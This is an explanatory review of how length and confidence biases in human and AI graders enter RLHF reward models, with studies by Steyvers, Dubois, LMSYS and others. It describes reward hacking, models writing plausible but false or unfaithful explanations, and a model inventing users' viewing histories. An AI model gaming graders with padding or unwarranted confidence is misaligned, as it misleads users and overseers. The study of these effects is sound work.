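# Length and confidence bias in human grading of model explanations, and how reward models exploit it

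## How graders' judgements of explanations become a training signal

When people judge text from language models, those with a length bias favour the longer of two texts even when the extra words add nothing correct or useful, and those with a confidence bias favour assured wording over hedging (wording that expresses doubt, such as "I am not sure"), whether or not the answer is right. These biases can affect training, because companies that build language models pay people, called graders, to rate or compare outputs and then train the models on the results. A model that does the same job is an AI grader. An explanation is text that a model offers in support of an answer, as a critique of one, or as an account of its own behaviour. Explanations are hard to grade because checking them often takes more time or expertise than the grader has.

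Suppose someone asks a model whether 2,047 is prime, and the model wrongly says yes (2,047 is 23 times 89). A grader with two minutes and no calculator has to choose between two explanations of that answer. The short one says, "Probably. I found no small factors, but I did not try them all." The long one, a full paragraph, notes that 2,047 is one less than 2 to the power 11, and that 3, 7, 31 and 127 are also one less than a power of 2 and are all prime. It points out that the exponent is prime in each of those cases, as 11 is. It then claims that a prime exponent guarantees a prime result, so there is no doubt about the answer. Everything before that last claim is true, but the claim itself is false and the answer depends on it. A grader who doesn't know the counterexample picks the long explanation because it seems better supported.

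The developer now has a preference pair, which consists of two outputs for the same prompt and a label showing which one the grader chose. The pair doesn't record that both explanations defend a falsehood, which is normal for this kind of data. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, with a September 2026 edition) that the chosen answer only has to beat the alternative shown, and that sometimes every output in a comparison is wrong. The label also omits how strongly the grader preferred the chosen output. Some early projects asked graders to mark their preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced the mark to a win or loss before training. Meta's Llama 2 team proposed a way to keep the strength of the preference, but developers usually use the plain label.

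### What a grader can observe

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, correct if its claims are true, and faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer. The long explanation of 2,047 is plausible and incorrect. It would be faithful if the model really relied on the false rule about exponents, but not if the model relied on some loose association between primes and odd numbers ending in 7 and brought in the exponents afterwards. A correct explanation can also be unfaithful, as when a model guesses the right answer and then gives a valid proof that had nothing to do with the guess.

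Graders observe plausibility directly, since their own reaction is the measurement. They can check correctness as far as their knowledge, time and tools allow, but they cannot check faithfulness from the text alone. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the standard argument that a person who understood the model well enough to confirm its explanation would not have needed the explanation. They concluded that human ratings of explanations measure plausibility, whatever graders are asked to judge.

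They extended the warning to a test that looks more objective: whether people perform better with the explanations than without them. In their thought experiment, a system highlights words in the input as the supposed grounds for its decision. It highlights random content words when the decision is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. Users soon learn to trust the highlights that look sensible and distrust those that don't, so their performance improves, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decided.

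The argument is slightly too strong if read as covering everything a person could do. Someone who can rerun the model on altered inputs can test an explanation, for instance by deleting the words it calls decisive and seeing whether the decision changes. Jacovi and Goldberg describe tests of this sort themselves. But these tests require running the model, which a grader comparing two texts on a screen cannot do. The tests also don't settle much yet. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models.

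A large set of preference pairs contains a lot of information about plausibility and some about correctness, but it contains information about faithfulness only to the extent that faithfulness correlates with the other two. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) connects this to how developers train language models, and argues that the models' explanations of their own answers are plausible by default.

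### From pairs to a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses pairs of answers that graders have compared to change a model. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern in 2022, and Lambert describes it in three steps. Developers first teach a raw language model to answer questions, using about 10,000 written examples. They then collect graders' comparisons (InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts) and fit a reward model, which gives any output a score that predicts what graders would choose. Finally, they have the language model, now called the policy, answer fresh prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT) and adjust it so that its answers score higher.

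The reward model is usually a language model itself, with a small extra layer that outputs one number. The link between that number and the graders' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two outputs, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Training adjusts the reward model to make the graders' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) across all pairs.

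Suppose 100 graders see the two explanations of 2,047 and 75 of them choose the long one. The best-fitting score difference is the natural logarithm of 75/25, or about 1.1, and σ(1.1) is about 0.75. The long and short explanations could score 1.6 and 0.5, or 101.6 and 100.5, because only the difference enters the formula. Rewards therefore rank explanations and give the distances between them, but no particular score marks an explanation as acceptable or true.

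A more serious gap is that the preference data do not show why a grader chose one explanation over another. The choice may reflect a spurious feature, a property that predicts graders' choices in the data but does not itself make an output better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a feature as spurious if the expected true quality of the output does not depend on it once the prompt and all other features are fixed. The paper also stresses that many different reward functions explain the same set of preferences, and that more data of the same kind does not fix this. For example, if the longer explanations in a dataset are nearly always more thorough too, a reward for length and a reward for thoroughness predict the same choices, so the pairs alone cannot show which of the two the fitted model has learned.

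### From the score to a changed model

Training the policy on the score alone would let it drift into odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the policy's outputs depart from those of the model it started from. (KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) The policy is trained to maximise

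average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where β sets the price of departing. This problem has an exact solution, which Lamparth and colleagues use in their analysis: the ideal policy takes the starting model's probability for each output, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose that in the 2,047 example the starting model writes the long explanation half the time and the short one the other half. With β at 1, the odds of the long explanation become 3 to 1, the same as the split among the graders. With β at 0.5 they become 9 to 1. With β at 0.1 they become 3 to the tenth power, or 59,049 to 1, so the policy almost never writes the short, hedged explanation that a quarter of the graders preferred. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, because real policies choose among a vast number of outputs and training never quite reaches the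 ideal. But the same mechanism can turn a tendency that most graders share weakly into something the model does nearly every time.

Best-of-n sampling has a similar effect without training the model. The developer samples n outputs and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. In the same example with n at 8, a long explanation is chosen unless all eight samples are short, which has a 1 in 256 chance of happening. Rejection sampling, a closely related method, then trains the model on the chosen outputs, typically picking from 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt. Other methods, the best known being direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjust the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. They solve the same problem from the same labels, so the policy can still pick up the graders' habits.

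### What counts as reward hacking, and what counts as bias

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving, or while harming, what the reward was meant to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal treatment in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a stand-in reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They prove that if every possible policy is allowed, including those that act at random, this condition holds only when one of the two rewards is constant, which makes it useless. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a narrower definition, in which hacking occurs when the optimised policy earns less true reward than the policy it began from. A model that gains reward by writing twice as much while explaining exactly as well as before is hacking in the broad sense, but not under this narrower definition.

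Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Anthropic looked for this problem. The team split its preference data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one model while tracking its score on the other. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first score stopped carrying over to the second. This method detects a policy that exploits quirks of one reward model. It is much worse at detecting a bias that graders share, because that bias is in both halves of the data and would raise both scores.

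Bias needs a definition that does not assume any reward model is right. Length or wording biases a judgement if changing it alters the judgement while correctness and useful content stay the same. The choice between the two explanations of 2,047 does not establish bias under this definition, because the longer, more confident explanation also makes more claims, and the grader may have chosen it for those claims. A general preference for longer explanations does not establish bias either, since people often want the extra detail, and a preference for detail is hard to distinguish from a preference for length.

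A proper test changes one feature at a time. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate a single feature, such as length or technical vocabulary. The model then rewrote each result to undo the exaggeration, so that both answers in a pair had the artifacts of machine rewriting and differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority vote counted as the human preference.

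Even so, responses that differ mainly in length can differ in other ways too. In the sample pair that illustrates length, one response is a ten-word sentence on the benefits of exercise, and the other expands it to about forty words. The longer version also adds a recommended daily duration, a mention of a stress hormone and the word "may". Someone who preferred it could be responding to any of these.

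The same definition applies to reward models, with the score in place of the grader's choice. A policy makes no such judgement, so the relevant measures are how its outputs change under training and whether they improve.

### What still depends on graders in 2026

Developers no longer train everything this way. In mathematics and programming, they can often check the answer automatically, for example against a known solution, and reward the policy for passing. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a newer approach in which a rubric breaks quality into explicit criteria, an AI grader assesses each one, and a formula combines the results. The reward therefore depends heavily on the AI grader. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) notes that rubrics also supplement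 automatic checks where a known answer exists.

Some rubric criteria require little judgement from the grader. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request about museum exhibits, in which one criterion is that the response must name exactly five artefacts. Other criteria in the same rubric are engaging language and a sense of intrigue, where the habits of the human or model grader can affect the score.

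Learned preferences still shape tone, style, general helpfulness and much else that can't be checked against a correct answer, and many training recipes combine them with automatic checks. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from 2025, finished with a stage that used automatic checks for reasoning problems and preference-based reward models for general use. How much of the preference data now comes from people is not public. A human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while one from an AI grader costs less than a cent. Even so, Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. His rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but low in bias, while AI data are the reverse. He must mean low relative to AI data, since he also lists verbosity and formatting habits among the biases that preference data can pass on to a model.

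Even in mathematics, explanations mostly have to be graded rather than checked automatically. An automatic check on whether 2,047 is prime would reject both explanations, because both defend the wrong answer. If the question were about 127, which is prime, a valid proof, the false rule about exponents, and a bare "yes" would all pass. A developer who wants the proof needs another way to reward it, and for explanations in ordinary prose this usually means asking a human or AI grader which text is better.

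## How length changes belief in an explanation

A grader who prefers one explanation to another has usually formed a view on whether the answer it supports is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured that view by showing people a question with a model's answer and explanation, then asking for the probability that the answer was correct. Their two main experiments had 301 participants, all native English speakers in the United States who signed up through an online research platform. Each participant judged 40 questions.

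GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions ranging from high-school to professional level. GPT-4o mini, which the paper calls GPT-4o, answered trivia questions in a word or two. Most participants knew little about the exam topics. After estimating how likely the model was to be right on an exam question, they chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They were in much the same position as a grader who can't check the answer and has only the explanation to rely on.

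### The calibration gap

Steyvers and colleagues measured the language model's confidence using the probabilities it assigned. For the exam questions, they took the probability that the model gave to its chosen option. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and took the probability it gave to "true". Participants never saw these numbers.

The researchers then scored the model's confidence and the participants' confidence on the same two measures. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. It is calculated by grouping answers by the confidence they received, finding how far each group's average confidence is from the share of its answers that were correct, and averaging those gaps, weighted by group size. If someone assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 answers and 60 are correct, the error is 0.30. AUC measures discrimination,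 as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| | Model's own confidence | Readers, default explanations | Readers, wording matched to model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5, AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
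| PaLM 2, AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini, calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o mini, AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

The second column comes from the first experiment, in which 122 people read the models' default explanations. Their AUC was around 0.6 for all three models, while the models' own confidence had an AUC of about 0.75 or more. The models' probabilities therefore held information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

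The difference in calibration error, which Steyvers and colleagues call the calibration gap, is less uniform, being large for the exam questions, where readers mostly erred by being too confident, but only 0.024 for the trivia questions. Some of the overconfidence may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They sampled roughly evenly across levels of model confidence, which brought in many more hard questions than usual. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a broad trivia sample correctly but only 63% of the questions in the experiment, so a reader who expected its ordinary performance would have looked overconfident. The sampling does not explain the low AUC, which depends on how readers ranked the answers and not on their overall level of trust.

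### Three lengths and three levels of confidence

The second experiment, with the remaining 179 participants, varied the length and stated confidence of the explanations. The researchers prompted each model to write at three lengths. Long explanations had a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5, 64 for PaLM 2 and 95 for GPT-4o mini, and short ones had medians of 34, 24 and 24. The briefest version had a median of 9 words and gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". At each length, the model wrote that it was not sure, somewhat sure or sure, which made nine versions for every question. Each participant saw only one version of a given question, and each version appeared about equally often across participants.

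Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised confidence. They report the evidence as Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real difference with how well they fit no difference. The factor was 25 for long explanations compared with short ones, and more than 100 for short explanations compared with the bare statement. Both are strong evidence of an effect, but Bayes factors do not measure its size.

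Long explanations, which had about ten times as many words as the bare statement, made people more confident but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average participant's AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement. The Bayes factor for that difference was 0.23, meaning that the data were about four times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one.

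Length could not have been a useful clue in this experiment, because the model chose its answer before writing the explanation, and the prompt set the length whether the answer was right or wrong. Participants had no way of knowing this. Outside the experiment, people who can give many reasons for an answer may well be right more often than people who can give none, so relying on length could be a sensible habit that fails when a writer can produce reasons for anything.

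But the experiment did not hold content fixed, which complicates calling the effect a length bias. One question was about what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. The answer is their velocity. GPT-3.5's short, confident explanation included the false statement that velocity "is conserved in collisions". The long, confident explanation correctly cited the conservation of momentum and added that the carts' different masses rule out equal momentum and equal kinetic energy. A physicist would have good reason to trust the long version more. The AUC result shows that, across many questions, such differences did not help these readers spot errors.

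Participants also trusted explanations more when they expressed more confidence, from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat sure" to "I am sure", with Bayes factors above 100 for each step and each model. Here too the content varied a little, because a model told to explain why it was unsure tended to produce actual doubts. One short, unsure explanation of the carts ended by naming a different option as correct. To check whether these differences mattered, Steyvers and colleagues ran a third experiment with 81 more people. The models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less confident while keeping the reasoning, and the pattern of trust was the same.

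### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

If people believe a model's stated confidence, it makes sense to make it accurate. Steyvers and colleagues tested this idea with a simple rule that chose the wording based on the model's own probability. For GPT-3.5, the explanation used "not sure" at 0.65 or below, "somewhat sure" above 0.65 and up to 0.75, and "sure" above 0.75. The cut-offs were 0.50 and 0.70 for PaLM 2, and 0.50 and 0.60 for GPT-4o mini.

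The researchers simulated this rule by keeping only the judgements from the second experiment where the participant happened to see the wording the rule would have chosen. No participant saw a system that followed the rule. The last column of the table gives the results. For GPT-3.5, readers' calibration error fell from 0.264 to 0.150 and their AUC rose from 0.589 to 0.694. Both measures also improved for the other two models.

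These figures are probably too favourable, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the average over all the cut-offs they tried is a calibration error of 0.203 and an AUC of 0.649. Both are still better than with the default explanations, but the improvement is only a little over half as large. The rule helped people recognise doubtful answers, but it did not help them answer the exam questions, because they didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

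The result complicates the idea of a confidence bias, because the same trust in confident wording misleads readers when the wording is unrelated to accuracy and helps them when it reflects a reasonably calibrated probability. Length bias has no equally obvious fix, since nobody expects an explanation's word count to indicate how likely the answer is to be true.

### Why more text persuades

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that participants read shallowly and used length as a cue. They connect this to older research on persuasion, including Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's 1984 work on the quantity and quality of arguments. In that account, people with low involvement, meaning the issue matters little to them, tend to take a peripheral route and rely on simple cues such as the number of arguments. People with more at stake tend to take a central route and weigh the quality of the arguments.

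Participants in this study fit the first description reasonably well. They earned a set fee of $8 or $5 and had no personal stake in the answers. Many paid graders are in a similar situation. Steyvers and colleagues also cite a 2023 study of peer review, in which people judged longer reviews more persuasive and informative even when the information in them was the same. That study comes closer to isolating the effect of length than anything in their own data.

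Still, the AUC result does not show that participants read carelessly, because someone could read all 115 words attentively and still lack the knowledge to tell a sound reason from an unsound one. Participants who rated their knowledge of a topic above 50% were not clearly better at judging GPT-3.5's answers than those who rated it lower (AUC 0.600 against 0.579). Better pay or clearer instructions might help an inattentive grader but would do little for one who cannot evaluate the argument.

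### Film recommendations and invented reasons

*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) found a similar association outside question answering, with explanations from a newer model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss 120b. The model explained why a recommender system had suggested a film. Online, 216 people each read eight explanations and rated each from 1 to 5 on six statements, such as whether it helped them understand the recommendation and whether it made them want to watch the film.

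Longer explanations received higher ratings. The Spearman correlation between word count and rating was 0.458 for humans and 0.506 for the 14 AI graders in the same study, where 0 means no relation between two rankings and 1 means they agree completely. Both groups also gave higher ratings to text that was harder to read by a standard formula.

The correlation is hard to attribute to length alone because the researchers also varied what information the model received. In the baseline condition, it received the recommender's actual path through its data, for example that the user had watched *Interstellar*, that *Interstellar* is a drama, and that the recommended film is also a drama. These explanations were the shortest, averaging about 28 words in a single sentence. People gave them a mean rating of 3.12, against 3.49 to 3.63 for the other four conditions they saw. Much of the correlation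 could therefore come from the baseline explanations, which were dry as well as short.

People gave their lowest ratings to the baseline, the only condition in the human study that gave the model access to the real reason for the recommendation. The best-rated condition gave the model neither that reason nor the user's viewing history, so its explanations could be faithful only by luck. It asked for an explanation that a layperson could follow and that would make the system more transparent. With no facts about the user, the model tended to invent a viewing history or a taste for some genre. The raters had little chance of catching these inventions because they were judging recommendations made for someone else. Wardatzky and colleagues note that people might do better with recommendations of their own.

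### Length and information

Graders produce preference pairs by choosing between two explanations, which no participant in these two studies did. There is plenty of evidence that people also favor longer text when they make such choices. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) examined 3,200 pairs sampled from OpenAssistant, a public collection of answers that people wrote and ranked. The preferred answer was longer in 1,894 pairs and shorter in 1,083. In the rest, the two answers were within ten words of each other in length. Excluding those, the longer answer was preferred 64% of the time.

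This preference isn't necessarily a bias, because people often want the extra detail. The same paper also points out that many requests have no correct length. Someone who asks for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff might want a few sentences or several pages, and a grader who isn't told which one they wanted has to guess.

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to separate out the legitimate part of the preference for longer responses. They propose that the quality a grader perceives in a response is roughly the sum of its desirability and its information mass. Desirability is the probability that the grader would accept the response. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse, but not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, measured as conditional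 entropy, and it usually grows with length.

The researchers tested the idea mainly with GPT-4 as the grader, so most of their evidence concerns AI graders. In the most telling test, they pasted the same response three times, which tripled its length without adding information. The tripled response lost to the original more often than it won. Responses padded with broad, unrelated detail also lost. When the researchers asked for a thorough answer that covered every relevant aspect, both the information mass and the win rate went up, so for this grader at least, extra length helped only when it added relevant information.

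The split is a good description, but it does not remove the problem with explanations. Entropy measures how much a text contains, and a false statement can contain as much as a true one. Desirability depends on what the grader accepts. The long explanation of why 2,047 is prime has more information mass than the short one, and a grader who misses the error will also find it highly desirable, so both parts of the formula raise its score.

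### Taking length out of the score

Developers who compare models by win rates have reason to remove the effect of length, because otherwise a model can climb a ranking by writing more. AlpacaEval, a widely used test, has a model answer 805 requests and asks an AI grader, GPT-4 Turbo, to compare each answer with a reference answer that GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

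Their correction is a regression, which estimates how much of each result goes with length and then subtracts that part. In simplified form,

P(model wins) = σ(model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + request term)

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The model term stands for how good the tested model is compared with the reference model, and the request term allows for some requests being harder than others. The coefficient φ is the effect of length. The function tanh levels off for large values, so that going from 100 to 200 words more than the reference counts for less than the first 100 did. After fitting the formula to the grader's choices, Dubois and colleagues set the length difference to zero and recalculated the win rate. The result estimates how often the model would have won if both answers had been equally long. With this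 correction, the win rates for concise and verbose answers moved to 41.9% and 51.6%.

Dubois and colleagues also had to guard against a way of cheating the correction. If a developer cut answers short whenever the model was doing badly, the bad answers would also be the short ones. The regression would then attribute the failures to length, and the correction would not count them against the model. To prevent this, they added a mild penalty on the length coefficient φ, so that the formula attributes poor results to the model first and only the remainder to length.

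The corrected ranking of models agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the p-value for the improvement was 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The improvement is slightly surprising because Arena voters also favour longer answers. The most likely reason is that GPT-4 Turbo favoured them more strongly than people did, so the correction brought its judgments closer to theirs.

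Hu and colleagues object that the correction departs from what people prefer. They collected human judgements of GPT-4's answers in three styles, comparing them once with AlpacaEval's usual reference answers and once with new references of similar length. Each figure below is the percentage of comparisons that the style won.

| Style of answer | People, usual reference | People, reference of similar length | AI grader, length-controlled |
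|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 29.6 | 35.2 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 56.0 | 54.1 |
| Detailed, with a request for relevance and logic | 66.7 | 58.9 | 49.4 |

Their criticism rests on comparing the last column with the first, where the differences reach 24 points. But the length-controlled figure estimates what would happen if the lengths were equal, so it is fairer to compare it with the middle column, where the differences are 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points. The largest is for the third style, which people preferred to references of similar length but which scores no better than average after the correction. This may be because, when nearly all of a model's answers are long, the regression can't easily separate the effect of length on wins from the effect of quality.

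The two human columns also show roughly how much length matters to people. Matching answers by length removed about half of the concise answers' disadvantage and about half of each detailed style's advantage. Some effect of length may remain after matching, because the bands were 200 words wide and a 40-word answer could still be compared with a 180-word one.

### From a coefficient to a probability

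*Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the operator of Chatbot Arena, applied the same idea to human votes. It added four features to the Bradley-Terry formula that ranks the models: the length of the answer and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. The length feature is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, then normalised. Before normalisation, answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) differ by 0.02, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33.

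Length had a coefficient of 0.249. Lists had 0.031, headings 0.024 and bold text 0.019. To turn the first of these into a probability, take two models that are equally good and format their answers alike, and let one answer be longer by one unit of the normalised feature. The longer answer's chance of winning is then

σ(0.249) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.249)) ≈ 0.562

or about 56 votes in 100 where equal lengths would give 50. Two units give 62. LMSYS do not define the unit. If they normalised in the usual way, by dividing by the standard deviation, then one unit is a fairly ordinary difference between two answers.

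Even an advantage of six votes in 100 was enough to change the ranking. With all four features controlled, Grok-2 mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Length accounted for much of the change, since controlling for it alone moved Grok-2 mini down to 15th. In training, if a reward model learned the same difference of 0.249 between two otherwise equal explanations, the ideal policy described in the previous section, with β at 0.1, would turn even odds into about 12 to 1 in favour of the longer one.

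### Why votes cannot show what length causes

A coefficient of 0.249 means that longer answers win more often after allowing for the other features in the formula, but it doesn't show that adding words to an answer would win it votes. In LMSYS's example, a model that works through a reasoning question step by step writes a longer answer and is also more likely to get it right. Voters may reward the correctness, but the formula doesn't measure whether each answer is correct, so the benefit is counted as an effect of length. Subtracting that effect then penalises the model for reasoning well. The coefficient could also understate the effect of length, if models pad their answers when they have nothing useful to offer and voters mark them down for it.

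LMSYS's own figures show how much a coefficient depends on what else is in the formula. When LMSYS left out length and controlled only for formatting, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 on the same votes. Answers with lists tend to be longer, so the list coefficient included part of the effect of length. The length coefficient of 0.249 could likewise include effects of correctness, thoroughness or relevance, which the formula omits. In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emoji and emotional tone to the formula, and the length coefficient barely moved, to 0.238. Tone is therefore unlikely to explain the effect, but the formula still omitted the three features that matter most.

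A single coefficient also averages over very different requests. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, a preliminary draft, Caoui (2025) models Arena votes with preferences that can vary by request. He finds that they vary a great deal, mainly over style, such as verbosity, readability, tone and formatting. For instance, people liked complex language in answers about mathematics and code but mostly disliked it in practical advice. A correction that applies the same length penalty to every request will therefore penalise some answers too much and others too little.

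Randomly assigning the length of answers would remove the confounding from which models write long answers and on which questions, and in 2024 LMSYS said they hoped to run such trials. Researchers would still have to choose what to add to the longer answers. Repetition keeps the content fixed, but when Hu and colleagues tried it, their AI grader judged the result unfavorably. Adding reasons lengthens an answer in a way that readers accept, but it also changes the content. Steyvers and colleagues added reasons, and could still learn something about them because they knew which answers were correct. Arena votes come with no record of which answers were correct, so they can't show whether the longer answer informed the voters who chose it or only reassured them.

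## How confident and technical wording changes judgements of correctness

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) showed college students two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, while the other was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities than the results justified. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments.

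Price and Stone explain this with a confidence heuristic, in which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. The advisers' confidence affected how knowledgeable the students thought the advisers were and, in the third experiment, how many stocks the students thought the advisers had called correctly. But an adviser who gives a stock a 95% chance of rising makes the same call as one who gives it a 65% chance, so being more confident does not produce more correct calls.

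The heuristic may be a poor guide to text from a language model, which can write "there is no doubt" as easily as "probably".

### When errors come to light

Confidence can also make people less credible when they turn out to be wrong. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) studied this with court testimony in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. Jarrett (2007) describes their two experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a transcript, in which a key witness was either absolutely sure or uncertain. When the witness made no error, students found the sure witness more credible. When the witness was wrong by an hour and a half about when a thief had left the victim's room, students found the sure witness less credible than the uncertain one.

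In the second experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses, one confident and one uncertain, who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. Participants believed the confident witness at first. After learning that both witnesses had been mistaken about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the uncertain witness more credible.

Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, interpret such results as showing that people presume confidence is a valid sign of being right unless they have other information. Once people see whether someone's confidence matches that person's accuracy, they judge the person by that match.

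Graders of model explanations choose one of two outputs and move on to the next pair, usually without learning which answer was right. If a confident explanation fools them, they get no feedback that would make them trust the next one less.

### Judging without feedback

In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested what happens when people get no feedback, or have to pay for it. In their second study, 377 people, mostly students, estimated the weights of five strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. Accurate estimates improved their chance of winning $100. After each estimate, they saw advice from a fictional adviser and could revise their answer. The adviser's confidence averaged either 95% or 30%, and the advice was either right for all five photographs or wrong for all five.

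When people got free feedback after each photograph, they followed accurate advisers much more than inaccurate ones, and the advisers' confidence did not significantly affect how much people followed their advice. People rated confident but inaccurate advisers as the least credible.

Without feedback, the accuracy of the advice made no difference. People moved 77% of the way towards the advice when it was right and 79% when it was wrong. Confidence now mattered a great deal. People moved 93% of the way towards advice from a confident adviser and 60% towards advice from an unsure one.

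A third group could buy feedback on the next photograph for one lottery ticket, and a perfect estimate earned two tickets. People bought the feedback about 32% of the time when their adviser was unsure and about 13% of the time when their adviser was confident. Confident advisers were therefore more persuasive and less likely to have their errors discovered.

Many graders are in a similar position to this third group, because they can look facts up but doing so takes time. If they behave the same way, they will check confident explanations least. But the feedback in the experiment arrived after the final estimate, so it could only help people judge the adviser, whereas a grader who checks a fact can still change the grade. Participants also had a good reason to defer, because they believed the adviser had seen a full-body photograph. Graders have no comparable reason to think a model knows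 more than they do, although many may assume it.

Not everyone follows the heuristic. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who did well on a test of reflective thinking tended to see very confident forecasters as less competent. This reversal disappeared when the context suggested that certainty was possible, so selecting reflective graders may not solve the problem. A reflective grader may see nothing suspicious in a confident proof, because someone can be certain whether a number is prime but not which team will win a match.

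Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one forecast to the next. A grader who sees only one or two outputs from a model at a time has little chance to notice whether its confidence varies.

### Feedback when confident answers are sometimes wrong

The advisers in Sah and colleagues' study were always right or always wrong, but a language model is right some of the time, which makes its confidence harder to judge even with feedback. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Relying on the Unreliable* with a game about the capitals of little-known countries. A fictional AI agent called Marvin answered each question with wording such as "I'm certain it's" or "I'm not sure, maybe it's". Players decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on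 a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking it up.

Each version of the game had 25 players and 50 rounds, with feedback after every round. When Marvin was confident only about right answers and hedged only about wrong ones, players made the correct choice 97% of the time. In the overconfident version, five of the first 20 answers were confident and wrong, and players relied on those five 73% of the time.

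This looks fairly sensible under the game's scoring, although Zhou and colleagues call it overreliance. In those 20 rounds, 66% of Marvin's confident answers were right, so relying on every one would have gained an average of about a third of a point per answer. The players had no way to tell which were wrong.

Marvin's wording matched its accuracy in the last 30 rounds, but players who had earlier seen it make confident errors chose correctly only 86% of the time. In another version, players who had first seen Marvin hedge right answers later chose correctly 98% of the time. Confident errors seem to have done more lasting damage to players' ability to use the wording, although 25 players per version is a small sample.

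A separate group of 25 saw only the beginnings of Marvin's answers and got no feedback. They relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when it opened confidently or with a plain statement such as "The answer is", and they chose to look up about 90% of the hedged ones. Readers therefore treat the absence of doubt as confidence, so an explanation can benefit from the confidence heuristic without claiming certainty.

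### The same tasks in different tones

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how confident wording affects people grading model outputs. They had five models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Some prompts contained only the task, and the others added one of four instructions that graders never saw. The cautious instruction told the model to sound uncertain, as if it did not know the topic, and the assertive one told it to sound authoritative and persuasive. The third asked for short words suitable for a child, and the fourth for complex language and technical terms.

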